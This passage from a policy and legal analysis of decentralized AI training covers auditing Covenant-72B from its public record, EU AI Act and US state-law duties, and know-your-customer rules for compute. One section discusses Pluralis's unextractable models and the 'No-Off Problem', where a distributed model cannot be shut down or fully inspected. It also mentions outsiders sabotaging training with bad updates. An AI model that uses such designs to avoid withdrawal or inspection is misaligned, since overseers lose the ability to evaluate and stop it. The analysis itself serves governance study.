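| Arrangement | Who holds the records | Is a partial rerun possible? | Whose consent or jurisdiction matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, one site | The laboratory | Yes, if it kept the data order, code and checkpoints | The laboratory, under the law of its home country and the site |
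| One company, many sites | The company; cloud providers also hold bills and usage data for rented chips | Yes, but the logs must show which machines took part at each moment | The company, plus the law of each country where it keeps data or logs |
| Whitelisted run | The coordinator has the plan and list of members; contributors have their own machine logs | For the contributors that saved their training state | The coordinator and each contributor, possibly in several countries |
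| Permissionless run | The coordinator has the plan, a public ledger has identifiers and scores, and contributors have the rest | The averaging, if the updates survive; local training only with the contributor's help | Nobody for public records; otherwise the coordinator and contributors whose names and countries may be unknown |
| Federated training on private data | The coordinator has the model's history; data owners have the text | Only on the owners' premises or in a sealed environment | Every data owner, under the privacy law that covers its data |

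Adding sites makes little difference to an auditor as long as one company is in charge. The main difficulty is finding runs that the company hasn't disclosed, which cloud providers' usage data could help with. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though they become less accurate when a developer divides the work among providers.

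The coordinator of a whitelisted run can make contributors agree to an audit before it admits them, with rules on which logs to keep and for how long. The coordinator of a permissionless run could write similar rules into its software and withhold rewards from anyone who broke them, but it couldn't make contributors answer questions after they had left.

Federated training doesn't require data to cross borders. Kryś and colleagues see this as a benefit, since countries could cooperate on a model and keep control of their own data. But an auditor who wants to read the data then has to go to each owner, or find someone there whom both the owner and the other participants trust.

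Silence is also harder to interpret in a network. When a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do. This seems fair when the company controls the records. But if 50 of 70 contributors cooperate and 20 never reply, an auditor can't fairly hold the missing replies against the coordinator, who has no power to compel them. The auditor also shouldn't treat the 50 as a representative sample, because contributors who cheated have the most reason not to reply.

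### Auditing Covenant-72B from its public record

An outside auditor of Covenant-72B can start with the full set of parameters, which Brundage and colleagues expect companies to open up only at AAL-3. Lidin and colleagues have also published a technical report and several checkpoints. The interviews and machine logs that would be routine at AAL-2 are much harder to get.

An auditor can easily identify the main corpus. Lidin and colleagues name it as DCLM, which anyone can download. However, they describe the 14.2 billion tokens from the end of training only by category, and the model card, the short description published with the model, omits them. An auditor who read only the card would conclude that the base model was trained only on DCLM.

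The architecture is public in enough detail to check the arithmetic. The technical report and model card together imply 855,654,400 parameters in each of 80 layers, and another 8,192 in a final scaling step. A language model also needs a table with one row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, here 8,192 numbers per row. With a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens and two such tables, one for reading tokens and one for predicting them, the total is

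$$80 \times 855{,}654{,}400 + 8{,}192 + 2 \times 262{,}144 \times 8{,}192 = 72{,}747{,}327{,}488$$

This is exactly the parameter count given in the technical report. Yet the report also gives a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens and describes one table that serves both purposes, which would make the total about 70.6 billion. The smaller vocabulary, 262,144 tokens, comes from Lidin and colleagues' model card. The most likely explanation is a harmless mistake in the technical report, and checking the downloadable parameters would settle the question. An outsider can catch this sort of error without anybody's permission.

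The schedule is mostly public too. According to the project's own post, Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*, the run started on September 12 with a target of 1.2 trillion tokens. The technical report gives the final total as about 1.1 trillion and records when the main changes happened. To extend the schedule, the team held the local learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) constant for 13,500 steps, and it reduced $\alpha$ after about 110,000 steps.

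The token count is harder to reconcile. Each accepted contribution covered almost 12 million tokens, an average round included 16.9 contributions, and the last pre-training checkpoint is from step 6,190. If each step is one round, the run processed about 1.23 trillion tokens, 12% more than in the technical report, and took about 91 days instead of 80. Some contributions may have covered less text than expected from the settings, or the official count may exclude some repeated text. The difference is well within the European Commission's 30% margin for compute estimates, but an auditor would want to check the coordinator's logs for the cause.

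An auditor can use the checkpoints to follow the model's development. One interim release, *Covenant72B*, contains the model after 420 billion tokens. Lidin and colleagues also report scores from before and after the final 90 rounds, which used the higher-quality data. The MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1, while the HellaSwag score fell from 81.4 to 80.6.

Those 90 rounds would be the best candidate for a partial rerun and would take the least compute to repeat. At the original contributors' pace, a single machine with eight B200s could process the 14.2 billion tokens in about 17 days. The rerun wouldn't reproduce the parameters exactly, but it could show whether this data explains the jump in the MMLU score and whether it included questions close to those in the exam. Nothing suggests that it did, but this is the least documented data in the run, and an auditor can't rule it out because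 the public record doesn't list the datasets.

An auditor can only infer what each contributor trained on from the validator's scores, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a participant may use extra data. It is also uncertain what code contributors ran. Learn Bittensor, a guide to the network, describes an apparently earlier setup in which participants who ran only the default software lost their places, so they had to customize it heavily. If this was also true of Covenant-72B, the published code isn't quite what trained the model.

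This weakens one of the better arguments for open networks. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, argues that users of a closed model can't know whether someone has poisoned it, whereas a decentralized project's design and data mix are public, "removing this entire risk category." Most of Covenant-72B's assigned mix is public, which helps an auditor find poison that was already in DCLM but not poison that a contributor added.

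The technical report gives no names or locations for the contributors, so an auditor can't tell whom to interview or which country's law applies to their records. The model card mentions more than 20 participants, while the technical report counts at least 70 identifiers. Both figures could be correct if the first is for a typical moment and the second is for the whole run, but neither is a count of people.

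The technical report also doesn't state how long anyone had to keep the submitted updates, which were stored in the contributors' own accounts. The accepted updates would take up about 200 terabytes. An auditor who had them, along with the starting parameters and the settings for each round, could repeat the averaging and check whether it produced the released model. This would take very little computing compared with training, and a match would show that the coordinator hadn't secretly added any training of its own. Without the updates, the auditor has to rely on the coordinator's account.

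The remaining records may become harder to find over time. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after the technical report appeared, in a dispute over who controlled the network. The public ledger doesn't depend on the company staying, but the company's private logs and its contacts with former contributors might be lost.

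An auditor could reasonably conclude from the public record that the released model has essentially the stated design and that most of the assigned training text came from DCLM. The auditor would be wrong to certify that no contributor had used anything else.

### A model that nobody holds whole

An auditor of Covenant-72B can download the finished model, but Pluralis Research wants to train models that no participant can copy. Long, who works there, argues that volunteers can't bear the cost of frontier training unless they share in the model's income, and that nobody will pay for access to a model that every participant can copy. Each participant would therefore hold only one stage, a block of consecutive layers, and the network would answer customers' questions by passing them through all the stages.

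A determined participant could still leave and rejoin under new names until it had held every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this by repeatedly changing the parameters on both sides of each boundary so that the changes cancel out. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its result by 6 and the next begins by multiplying by 5, for a combined factor of 30. The network picks a random number, say 2, then multiplies the 6 by it and divides the 5 by it. The values become 12 and 2.5, and their product is still 30. Next time the random number is 4, and the values become 48 and 0.625, which also multiply to 30. But a participant who had saved the 12 and later obtained the 0.625 would get 7.5 instead of 30, so the two saved values would be useless together.

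The real method uses matrices. If $V$ is the last matrix of one stage and $U$ the first matrix of the next, the participants choose a random invertible matrix $T$ and replace $V$ with $VT$ and $U$ with $T^{-1}U$. The combined result doesn't change:

$$(VT)(T^{-1}U) = VU$$

They then discard $T$. To join slices from different times, an attacker would need the product of all the random matrices used in between.

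Long and colleagues tested this on two existing models with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, the models' predictions were practically the same as before, as long as the software kept a high-precision copy of the parameters. A model assembled from mismatched slices predicted text about as badly as an untrained one, and repairing it took at least 60% of the compute needed to train it from scratch. That is a strong deterrent for a large model, though Long's 2024 paper had set the threshold at more than 100%. The experiments simulated the network on a single machine, so they don't show how the method would work among real participants, some of them hostile.

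This reverses the auditor's situation with Covenant-72B, because the code and data can all be public but nobody can hand over the model. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method stops people from inspecting or disabling the parameters. An auditor could still send questions through the network and judge the answers, much as in an AAL-1 audit, so their claim that this restriction prevents safety evaluations goes a little too far. But the auditor couldn't fine-tune a private copy to see what the model can do without safeguards.

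An auditor would also find it harder to confirm that the network was still running the model that had passed the audit. Normally an auditor can hash the parameters and compare the hash later. Here the parameters might change every 30 seconds even if the model's behavior stayed the same, so the auditor would have to compare the model's answers to a fixed set of questions.

The slices fit together if they all date from the same interval between changes, so an auditor could in principle assemble the model by persuading one holder of each stage to submit a slice at the same moment. But the network assigns stages at random without telling participants which one they have, and an attacker could also use any procedure that made the slices easy to collect. An auditor could more easily give one holder known inputs and check the outputs. This would show whether that stage was calculating correctly,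 but the auditor couldn't judge whether it was safe or dangerous, because a single stage has no behavior of its own.

Long and colleagues suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model together and that the network continuously log test results for outsiders. A network could go further and agree before training to run certain experiments for an auditor, such as fine-tuning the model without its safeguards and discarding the result. Either way, the auditor would depend on the participants' cooperation and could see only what the network's rules allowed.

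Even a damning audit might not get the model withdrawn. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem". The model keeps running as long as enough participants stay online to hold all its stages, and those who earn money from it have a reason to stay. During training, outsiders could try to sabotage a dangerous model by joining the network and submitting bad updates. But this is less likely to work as the network gets better at detecting false work, which an auditor of its training would want it to do.

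## Who is legally answerable, and what must they disclose?

Unlike an auditor, who can only request a contributor's logs, a regulator can demand them, but only if a law puts the duty to answer on a person or company the regulator can find. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules of this kind, and it puts nearly all the duties for a general-purpose model on one party, the provider.

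### Who counts as the provider

A provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This definition applies whether or not the provider charges for the model or has an office in the EU. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, for example by uploading it to a public site for download.

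The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this definition to some common situations. If company A hires company B to develop a model and A then releases it, A is the provider. A is also the provider if it uploads its own model to a website that C runs. The example closest to decentralized training is a model that various individuals or organizations develop for a "collaborative or consortium". The provider is then usually the coordinator, but it may be the collaborative or consortium itself, and the Commission wants each case assessed separately. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the answer depends on the facts and the partners' contracts. Contributors to a permissionless run may have no contract beyond the rules built into the software, so the answer would probably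 depend on the facts alone.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so they are the best available guide to what a coordinator can expect.

All this applies only to general-purpose models. Besides exceeding $10^{23}$ FLOP, such a model must normally be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Covenant-72B meets both conditions. So does Consilience, but the Commission makes an exception for models that can't competently perform a wide range of tasks, and Consilience might qualify for it because it scores no better than chance on MMLU.

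### What the provider has to disclose

Providers write most of their required documentation for officials. According to the European Commission, the technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, training and testing data, compute and energy consumption. The provider gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request. The provider also gives a second set of documents to companies that build products on the model, covering such things as the type of data, its provenance and how the provider selected it.

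The provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. The Commission released a template for this summary on July 24, 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting rights holders' notices that opt their work out of data mining.

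None of these lists mentions the people who supplied the computing power, so a coordinator could apparently meet all of these duties without knowing who its contributors were.

Further duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. That can be long before training ends, because the Commission expects providers to estimate the total before they start. It reasons that large runs need planning and that developers reserve compute in advance. This only partly fits a permissionless run such as Covenant-72B, whose coordinator planned the number of tokens but couldn't reserve anybody's chips. Providers whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life.

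| Duty | Closed model | Open-source exemption applies | Systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
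| Notifying the Commission, evaluating and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

### The open-source exemption and token rewards

The exemption in the middle column has three conditions. The license must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The parameters must be public, along with information on the architecture and how to use the model. Nobody may make money from access to the model. A license fails the first condition if it forbids commercial use or requires large companies to buy a separate license, but it may require users to credit the developers.

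The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that a model with public parameters is already transparent. It admits that an open release may reveal little about the training data, so the summary and the copyright policy remain compulsory. The same reasoning would apply to the history of a decentralized run, because parameters don't show which machines did the work or what happened to rejected updates. But an exempt provider doesn't have to prepare the document where an official would look for an account of the training process.

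Networks such as Bittensor pay contributors in tradable tokens, which raises the question of whether their models count as free. The Commission defines monetization broadly, to include charging for commercial use, requiring users to buy support before they can get the model, and offering the model only on the provider's own website, with a fee or advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in return for access generally counts too. Optional paid services don't count, as long as the model itself stays free.

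Tokens paid to contributors are on neither list. They probably don't count as monetization, because the Act is concerned with what people have to give to use the model, and here the tokens go to the people who made it. A user who downloads Covenant-72B pays nothing. This is an inference from the guidelines, and a less favorable reading is possible. The Commission says monetization covers more than charging a price, so it might object if a company gave away a model mainly to raise the value of tokens it held. If users had to spend tokens to send the model questions and couldn't get it any other way, the tokens would clearly be a fee for access.

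By the same reasoning, the models that Pluralis Research wants to build would not qualify for the exemption, because customers would pay for access and nobody would publish the parameters. Whoever counted as the provider would have to supply the full technical documentation, even if all the code and data were public.

### Enforcement so far

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require changes, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 15 million euro figure matters most for small coordinators, since it is the maximum fine even for a company with hardly any revenue.

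In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. It did not change the schedule for the duties for general-purpose models or the AI Office's powers, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission evaluates a model. The Commission can require access to the model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, including access beyond what the provider's own employees have. The provider must make sure that no technical constraint seriously hampers the evaluation. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. All these orders go to the provider. If the Commission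 asked for the parameters of one of Pluralis's models, the provider would seem to be in breach, because the model is designed so that no single party can produce them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the office now expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria and drafted their documents. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The same issue describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build up the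 ability to verify such claims, including those about compute.

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With so few people and several frontier laboratories to watch, it seems unlikely to spend much time on a network whose best model is years behind, though a complaint could change that. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) describes new channels for companies that build on a model to report its provider, and for people who work with a provider to report violations securely. A contributor who noticed others training on stolen text might count as working with the provider, though this is untested.

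### State laws in the United States

American states have mostly aimed their laws at the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models above the state's $10^{26}$ FLOP threshold. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained such a model or initiated its training, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power for it. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of the law. SB 53 does not require anyone to disclose training data.

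The definition would be awkward to apply to a decentralized run of that size. No contributor would have used $10^{26}$ operations alone. The coordinator would have initiated the training but might not own any chips, so a court would have to decide whether it had "used" the network's computing power, which it probably had in the ordinary sense of the word. Even so, a startup coordinator would rarely have $500 million in revenue, so it would have to produce the short reports and little else.

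New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Such an audit duty would be hard for a permissionless network to meet, but no existing network is nearly large enough for it to apply.

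The state law most relevant to decentralized training is California's AB 2013, which has no compute or revenue threshold. It applies to anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system that the public in California can use, whether or not they charge for it. Since January 2026, these developers have had to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must give the datasets' sources or owners and their approximate size. It must also state whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general rules on unfair competition. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to strike the law down, arguing that it forces companies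 to give up trade secrets and to speak against their will.

The federal government might also displace these laws. In December 2025, the president signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But only an act of Congress or a court ruling can override a state statute, not the order itself. In November 2026, New York was still registering developers for its new regime.

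### One company on several clouds

Suppose a company trains a model on chips rented from three cloud companies in three countries, then sells access to the model in the EU. The company that trained the model is the provider. The cloud companies have no obligations under these rules because they supply computing but don't release the model under their own names. Where the chips are located doesn't matter, because the Act applies to any model that reaches the EU market.

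Splitting the run doesn't help the company avoid a threshold either, because the compute from all three clouds is added together. If the total exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP, the company has to notify the Commission. If it exceeds $10^{26}$ and the company is large enough, the state laws apply as well.

The Commission will have difficulty checking what the provider reports, because its new procedures for evaluating a model apply to the provider and not to the cloud companies. A cooperative provider might give the Commission all it needs, but it is less clear how the Commission would get a cloud company's records if the provider had reason to hide them.

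Legal responsibility would be harder to assign if two companies shared the training run and each released the result under its own name. Both would seem to be providers of the same model under the wording of the definition.

### Covenant-72B

The definition of a provider has two parts. The first concerns who developed the model or had it developed. Covenant AI could say that a network trained Covenant-72B, because anyone could contribute. But Lidin and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company, controlled nearly everything except who supplied the chips. They counted at most 20 contributions in each round, and largely the same people developed the software that chose among the contributors.

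The team's decisions to extend the training schedule and later lower the step size are stronger evidence, because they show that somebody was in charge during the run. A network without a coordinator would have needed some way to agree on such decisions, but here a few people made them and the contributors' machines evidently carried them out.

The team also did the final conversational training itself, in two stages totaling 57,000 steps. This may carry less legal weight than it seems to. Under the guidelines, an outsider who modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For Covenant-72B, that would be roughly 370 billion tokens of further training. The conversational training used 14.8 billion, so an unrelated company that did the same work would not have become a provider. The training is useful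 mainly as further evidence that the team treated the model as its own.

There is little doubt about the second part of the definition, which concerns who placed the model on the market. The team published the checkpoints under the Covenant name with Apache, a standard open-source license. By granting a license, the team claimed the right to decide how others may use the model. Even if the network did all the development, a company that has others develop a model and releases it under its own name is still the provider.

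The Act covers models that are given away as well as those that are sold. Covenant AI distributed its model for free, but it still seems to be engaged in a commercial activity, because it recruits paid contributors to build a model for general use. The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research (as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but Covenant AI would have difficulty claiming this exemption because any business may download the model and sell services with it.

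Bittensor is less likely to be the provider. It supplied the ledger and the rewards, so it is more like the website in the Commission's example than the developer. Covenant AI's later break with Bittensor would not change who had released the model. Covenant AI is therefore most likely the provider, and that conclusion doesn't require identifying any contributors.

The company appears to owe only the copyright policy and the public summary. The model is far below the threshold for systemic risk, and its Apache license and public parameters seem to satisfy the open-source exemption, if token rewards don't count as monetization. Because the model came out after August 2, 2025, the company can't use the extra time the Act allows for older models.

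The summary would be easy for DCLM, which made up almost 99% of the text, but would take more work for the data used at the end of training, which the team has described only by category. The company may also be unable to make the summary complete, because the Act requires it to cover the content used for training, and a coordinator knows only what it assigned. The Commission lets providers of older models leave out information about training data that is no longer available, as long as they disclose and justify the omission, but its guidelines don't offer the same allowance for newer models. Extending the allowance to data that contributors added without the coordinator's knowledge would be sensible, but the Commission would have to say so.

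In California, AB 2013 probably applies too, if a downloadable chat model counts as a system that the public can use. The team designed and coded the model, so the team fits the definition of a developer regardless of who owned the chips. Its summary would have to give the sources or owners of the datasets, so a list of categories also looks inadequate under this law. The frontier laws don't apply, because the model used about 1/210 of the compute in SB 53's threshold.

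### A run with no coordinator

In a hypothetical case that no run has yet matched, somebody publishes training software anonymously. Strangers' machines find one another, choose a dataset by vote and train a model as large as Covenant-72B. The finished parameters circulate on a file-sharing network with nobody's name on them.

Each person the Commission might pursue meets only part of the definition. The programmer wrote the tools but may have had nothing to do with this model. The first person to upload the parameters released them but didn't necessarily develop them, and may not have released them commercially or under any name. The contributors developed the model together, and the guidelines allow a collaborative to be the provider, but the Commission would still have to find someone it could contact and fine.

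A court could try to treat the whole group as one defendant. In 2023 a federal court in California held that Ooki DAO, an organization whose token holders ran a trading service by voting, could be liable under commodities law, although no company operated it. Nobody appeared to defend the case, so the court decided it by default. California's AB 2013 includes partnerships among possible developers, and people who run a business together for profit can form a partnership without meaning to. Contributors who voted on the data and shared the income might therefore jointly owe a training-data summary. This argument is speculative, and it would work only against members the state could identify.

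The law is easier to enforce against companies that use the model afterwards, but not in every case. If the model first appears outside the EU and a company then builds it into a product for the EU market, the guidelines treat the original developer as the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use in the EU. If it has, the company that built the product becomes the provider. The Commission could therefore hold that company responsible if an anonymous network had stated "not for use in Europe", but if the network had stated nothing, the provider would be one that nobody could find.

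The company would still be responsible for its own product, which may deter it from using such a model in some products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restates a rule that makers of high-risk systems must have a written agreement with whoever supplies the AI model inside, covering the information and technical access the makers need to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that wanted to build hiring software on the orphaned model would have no supplier to sign the agreement with. It seems that the company could not lawfully sell that software in the EU once the postponed high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027. Hobbyists, and businesses with products outside the high-risk categories, would not face this obstacle.

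### What contributors owe

Supplying chips to a training run does not make anyone a provider. A contributor is in much the same position as company B in the Commission's example, which does the work for somebody else's model. Contributors don't have to keep logs, describe their data or give their names unless the coordinator makes this a condition of taking part. Under SB 53, a single contributor would not have used enough compute to count as a developer. AB 2013 is less clear, because a contributor does in some sense help to "produce" the model, but a court would more naturally look to whoever designed and released it.

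A contributor can later become a provider by modifying and releasing the finished model. For example, a contributor who trained Covenant-72B on another 400 billion tokens and released it under a new name would pass the one-third threshold. Their duties would cover only the new training and the data used for it.

The guidelines concern only the AI Act, so other laws still apply directly to contributors. A contributor who copies pirated books onto its own disks may be liable under copyright law, whether or not the coordinator knew. A hospital that trains a shared model on its patients' records must have a legal basis under data protection law, even if the records never leave the building. In a federated run, the coordinator has to publish a summary of text it has never seen, but the data owners may therefore have heavier legal duties overall.

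## Why do transparency rules meet resistance in decentralized networks?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws require a coordinator to find out who supplied the computing power for a model. Governments could add such a rule, but many of the affected networks advertise that anyone can join without giving a name. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that this makes them unusually hard to regulate.

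### Kembery's argument

The dissertation, written at Cambridge in July 2024, begins with an assumption behind most AI regulation: powerful models need huge data centers, which only a few well-known companies can afford, so regulators know where to look. Kembery lists five developments that weaken this assumption, including decentralized computing. This category covers both decentralized runs and compute marketplaces such as Akash, where customers rent chips from many independent owners to train or run their own models.

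Kembery argues that both make it harder to see who is developing what, which leads to worse policy and lets unsafe models go unnoticed. Marketplaces could be required to identify their customers, but Kembery doubts that they would do so, even if it were technically feasible, because open access is part of what they sell. Akash, for example, had criticized the "cautious approach to technological progress" and promoted a service on which anyone could run open models "without unnecessary restrictions". If one marketplace started asking for names, its privacy-conscious buyers and sellers could move to another. A marketplace may also be based in a different country from the people who train models on it, which makes enforcement harder.

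Kembery is more worried that malicious people could rent chips this way to build small, dangerous models, or to strip the safeguards from existing ones. If the model itself is spread across many sites, a regulator might have to act against every one of them. The dissertation's example is DiPaCo, a Google DeepMind design that could involve 256 separate entities. (In Google's own experiments, of course, there was only one.)

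Kembery concedes that the networks were tiny at the time. Akash offered 85 NVIDIA A100 processors, while a mid-sized company such as Stability AI might own 5,400. If research showed that marketplaces of this size added no real risk, Kembery would want governments to protect them from over-regulation.

### Do the premises hold?

The claim that these networks insist on open access is only partly right. For Akash, Kembery relies on the company's promotional writing, which is weak evidence of what it required of users even in 2024. The training networks' behavior is better evidence. Prime Intellect admitted only approved participants to INTELLECT-1 in 2024, and Nous Research did the same for Consilience. In 2025, after developing software to check contributors' work, Prime Intellect let anyone contribute to SYNTHETIC-2. Approval seems to have been mainly a substitute for checking. This supports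 Kembery's prediction better than the promotional writing does, because a network that can verify contributors' work has little reason of its own to ask who they are.

There is less evidence that users value privacy. Kembery assumes this in the main argument but later lists it as an open research question. Customers may come for low prices or short contracts, and those who come for the price would probably accept an identity check. Some may be willing to give their names but not to explain what they are computing. Contributors who earn tokens may have to identify themselves anyway, since many exchanges that convert tokens to dollars ask for identification.

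Moving elsewhere is easier for some participants than for others. Covenant AI left Bittensor a month after reporting on its model, though over a dispute about control, not disclosure. A customer who needs a few chips for a weekend can presumably switch marketplaces easily. A long-standing contributor to a network like Bittensor would lose the rating attached to its identifier by leaving, and the owner of a rack of B200s can't easily move it to another country. The most advanced chips also come from very few suppliers, so a government with influence over them may be able to reach owners who would otherwise ignore it.

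### Know-your-customer rules for computing

Banks have to verify their clients' identities, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar rules for compute providers in the United States, which are usually cloud companies. A provider would identify any customer that used enough computing power to train a frontier model. If the customer were a company, the provider would also identify its beneficial owners, the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it.

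A recent case shows why the owners matter. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, got access to the chips at a data center in Norway through Nscale, a British cloud company. The customer on the contract was Spring, ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary, which brought in 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not directly mention ByteDance.

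Egan and Heim suggested starting the checks at about the amount of compute used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, so that only a handful of customers would be affected. Cloud companies can calculate a customer's compute use from its bills, without looking at its data or code. They would keep a running total for each customer and begin the checks before it reached the threshold.

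For customers above the threshold, the provider would keep the company's registration details and a list of its directors. For owners and key staff, it would record dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. It would also ask for a general description of the project, investigate any subletting where relevant, and record whether it supplied or refused the customer. It would report to the government any customer who matched a high-risk profile, such as being on a sanctions list or having unclear funding.

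The customer's stated purpose is harder to verify, especially because some cloud companies sell services that prevent them from seeing what a customer is doing. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how many chips the customer rents and how those chips are connected. These clues work poorly for decentralized training because a single machine with eight chips may be helping to train a large model. Kryś and colleagues add that participants could delay their exchanges to disguise the pattern.

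The scheme also fits a marketplace better than a decentralized run. On a marketplace, the customer is the person using the chips, whom a regulator would want to identify, although someone would have to decide whether the marketplace or each chip owner should check. In a decentralized run, the contributors provide the compute and their customer is the coordinator. Taken literally, the rules would require contributors to Covenant-72B to identify Covenant AI, whose name is already public. The rules would reveal a contributor's name only if the contributor rented chips from a cloud company and used enough of them. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A contributor whose work went into every round of Covenant-72B would have supplied about $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, roughly 700 times less.

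### What became of the American proposals

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argued that compute providers should have legal obligations connected with AI development. The US government was already moving in that direction. In October 2023, an executive order from President Biden directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The comment period for the department's proposal closed in April 2024, and *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) predicted final rules by the end of the year. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no general requirement seems to have taken effect.

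The order had also introduced reporting for very large computing clusters. According to Ansari, this applied to clusters that could perform more than $10^{20}$ operations a second and had connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. A network of contributors on ordinary internet connections would not have met the second condition, no matter how many chips it had.

*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, calls for a know-your-customer regime and reports that the idea still has support in both parties. It describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted NVIDIA chips through Amazon's cloud. This became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

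A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) makes identity checks a condition for exporting some chips. Companies that want a license to sell certain chips to China or Macau must show that the recipient will screen remote users rigorously. They must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or whose parent companies have headquarters there. This is much narrower than a duty on every cloud company.

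### The November 2026 chip-access rule

Until recently, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that American exporters needed a license to ship to it. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Commerce Department had maintained since 2009 that its export regulations did not cover renting out computing power. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around controls on chip shipments.

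Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide and covers chips already abroad if somebody later starts using them this way. Data centers that were already supplying such companies have 90 days to get a license. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

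"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For a B200 using 16-bit numbers, this is about

$$2{,}250 \times 16 = 36{,}000$$

so the limit is equivalent to about 333 B200s. The table compares it with the total capacity in three cases, and assumes that each of the 24 or so contributors in an average round of Covenant-72B had eight chips.

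| Case | Chips | Total TPP | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash in 2024 | 85 A100s | 0.42 million | 4% |
| Covenant-72B, average round | About 192 B200s | 6.9 million | 58% |
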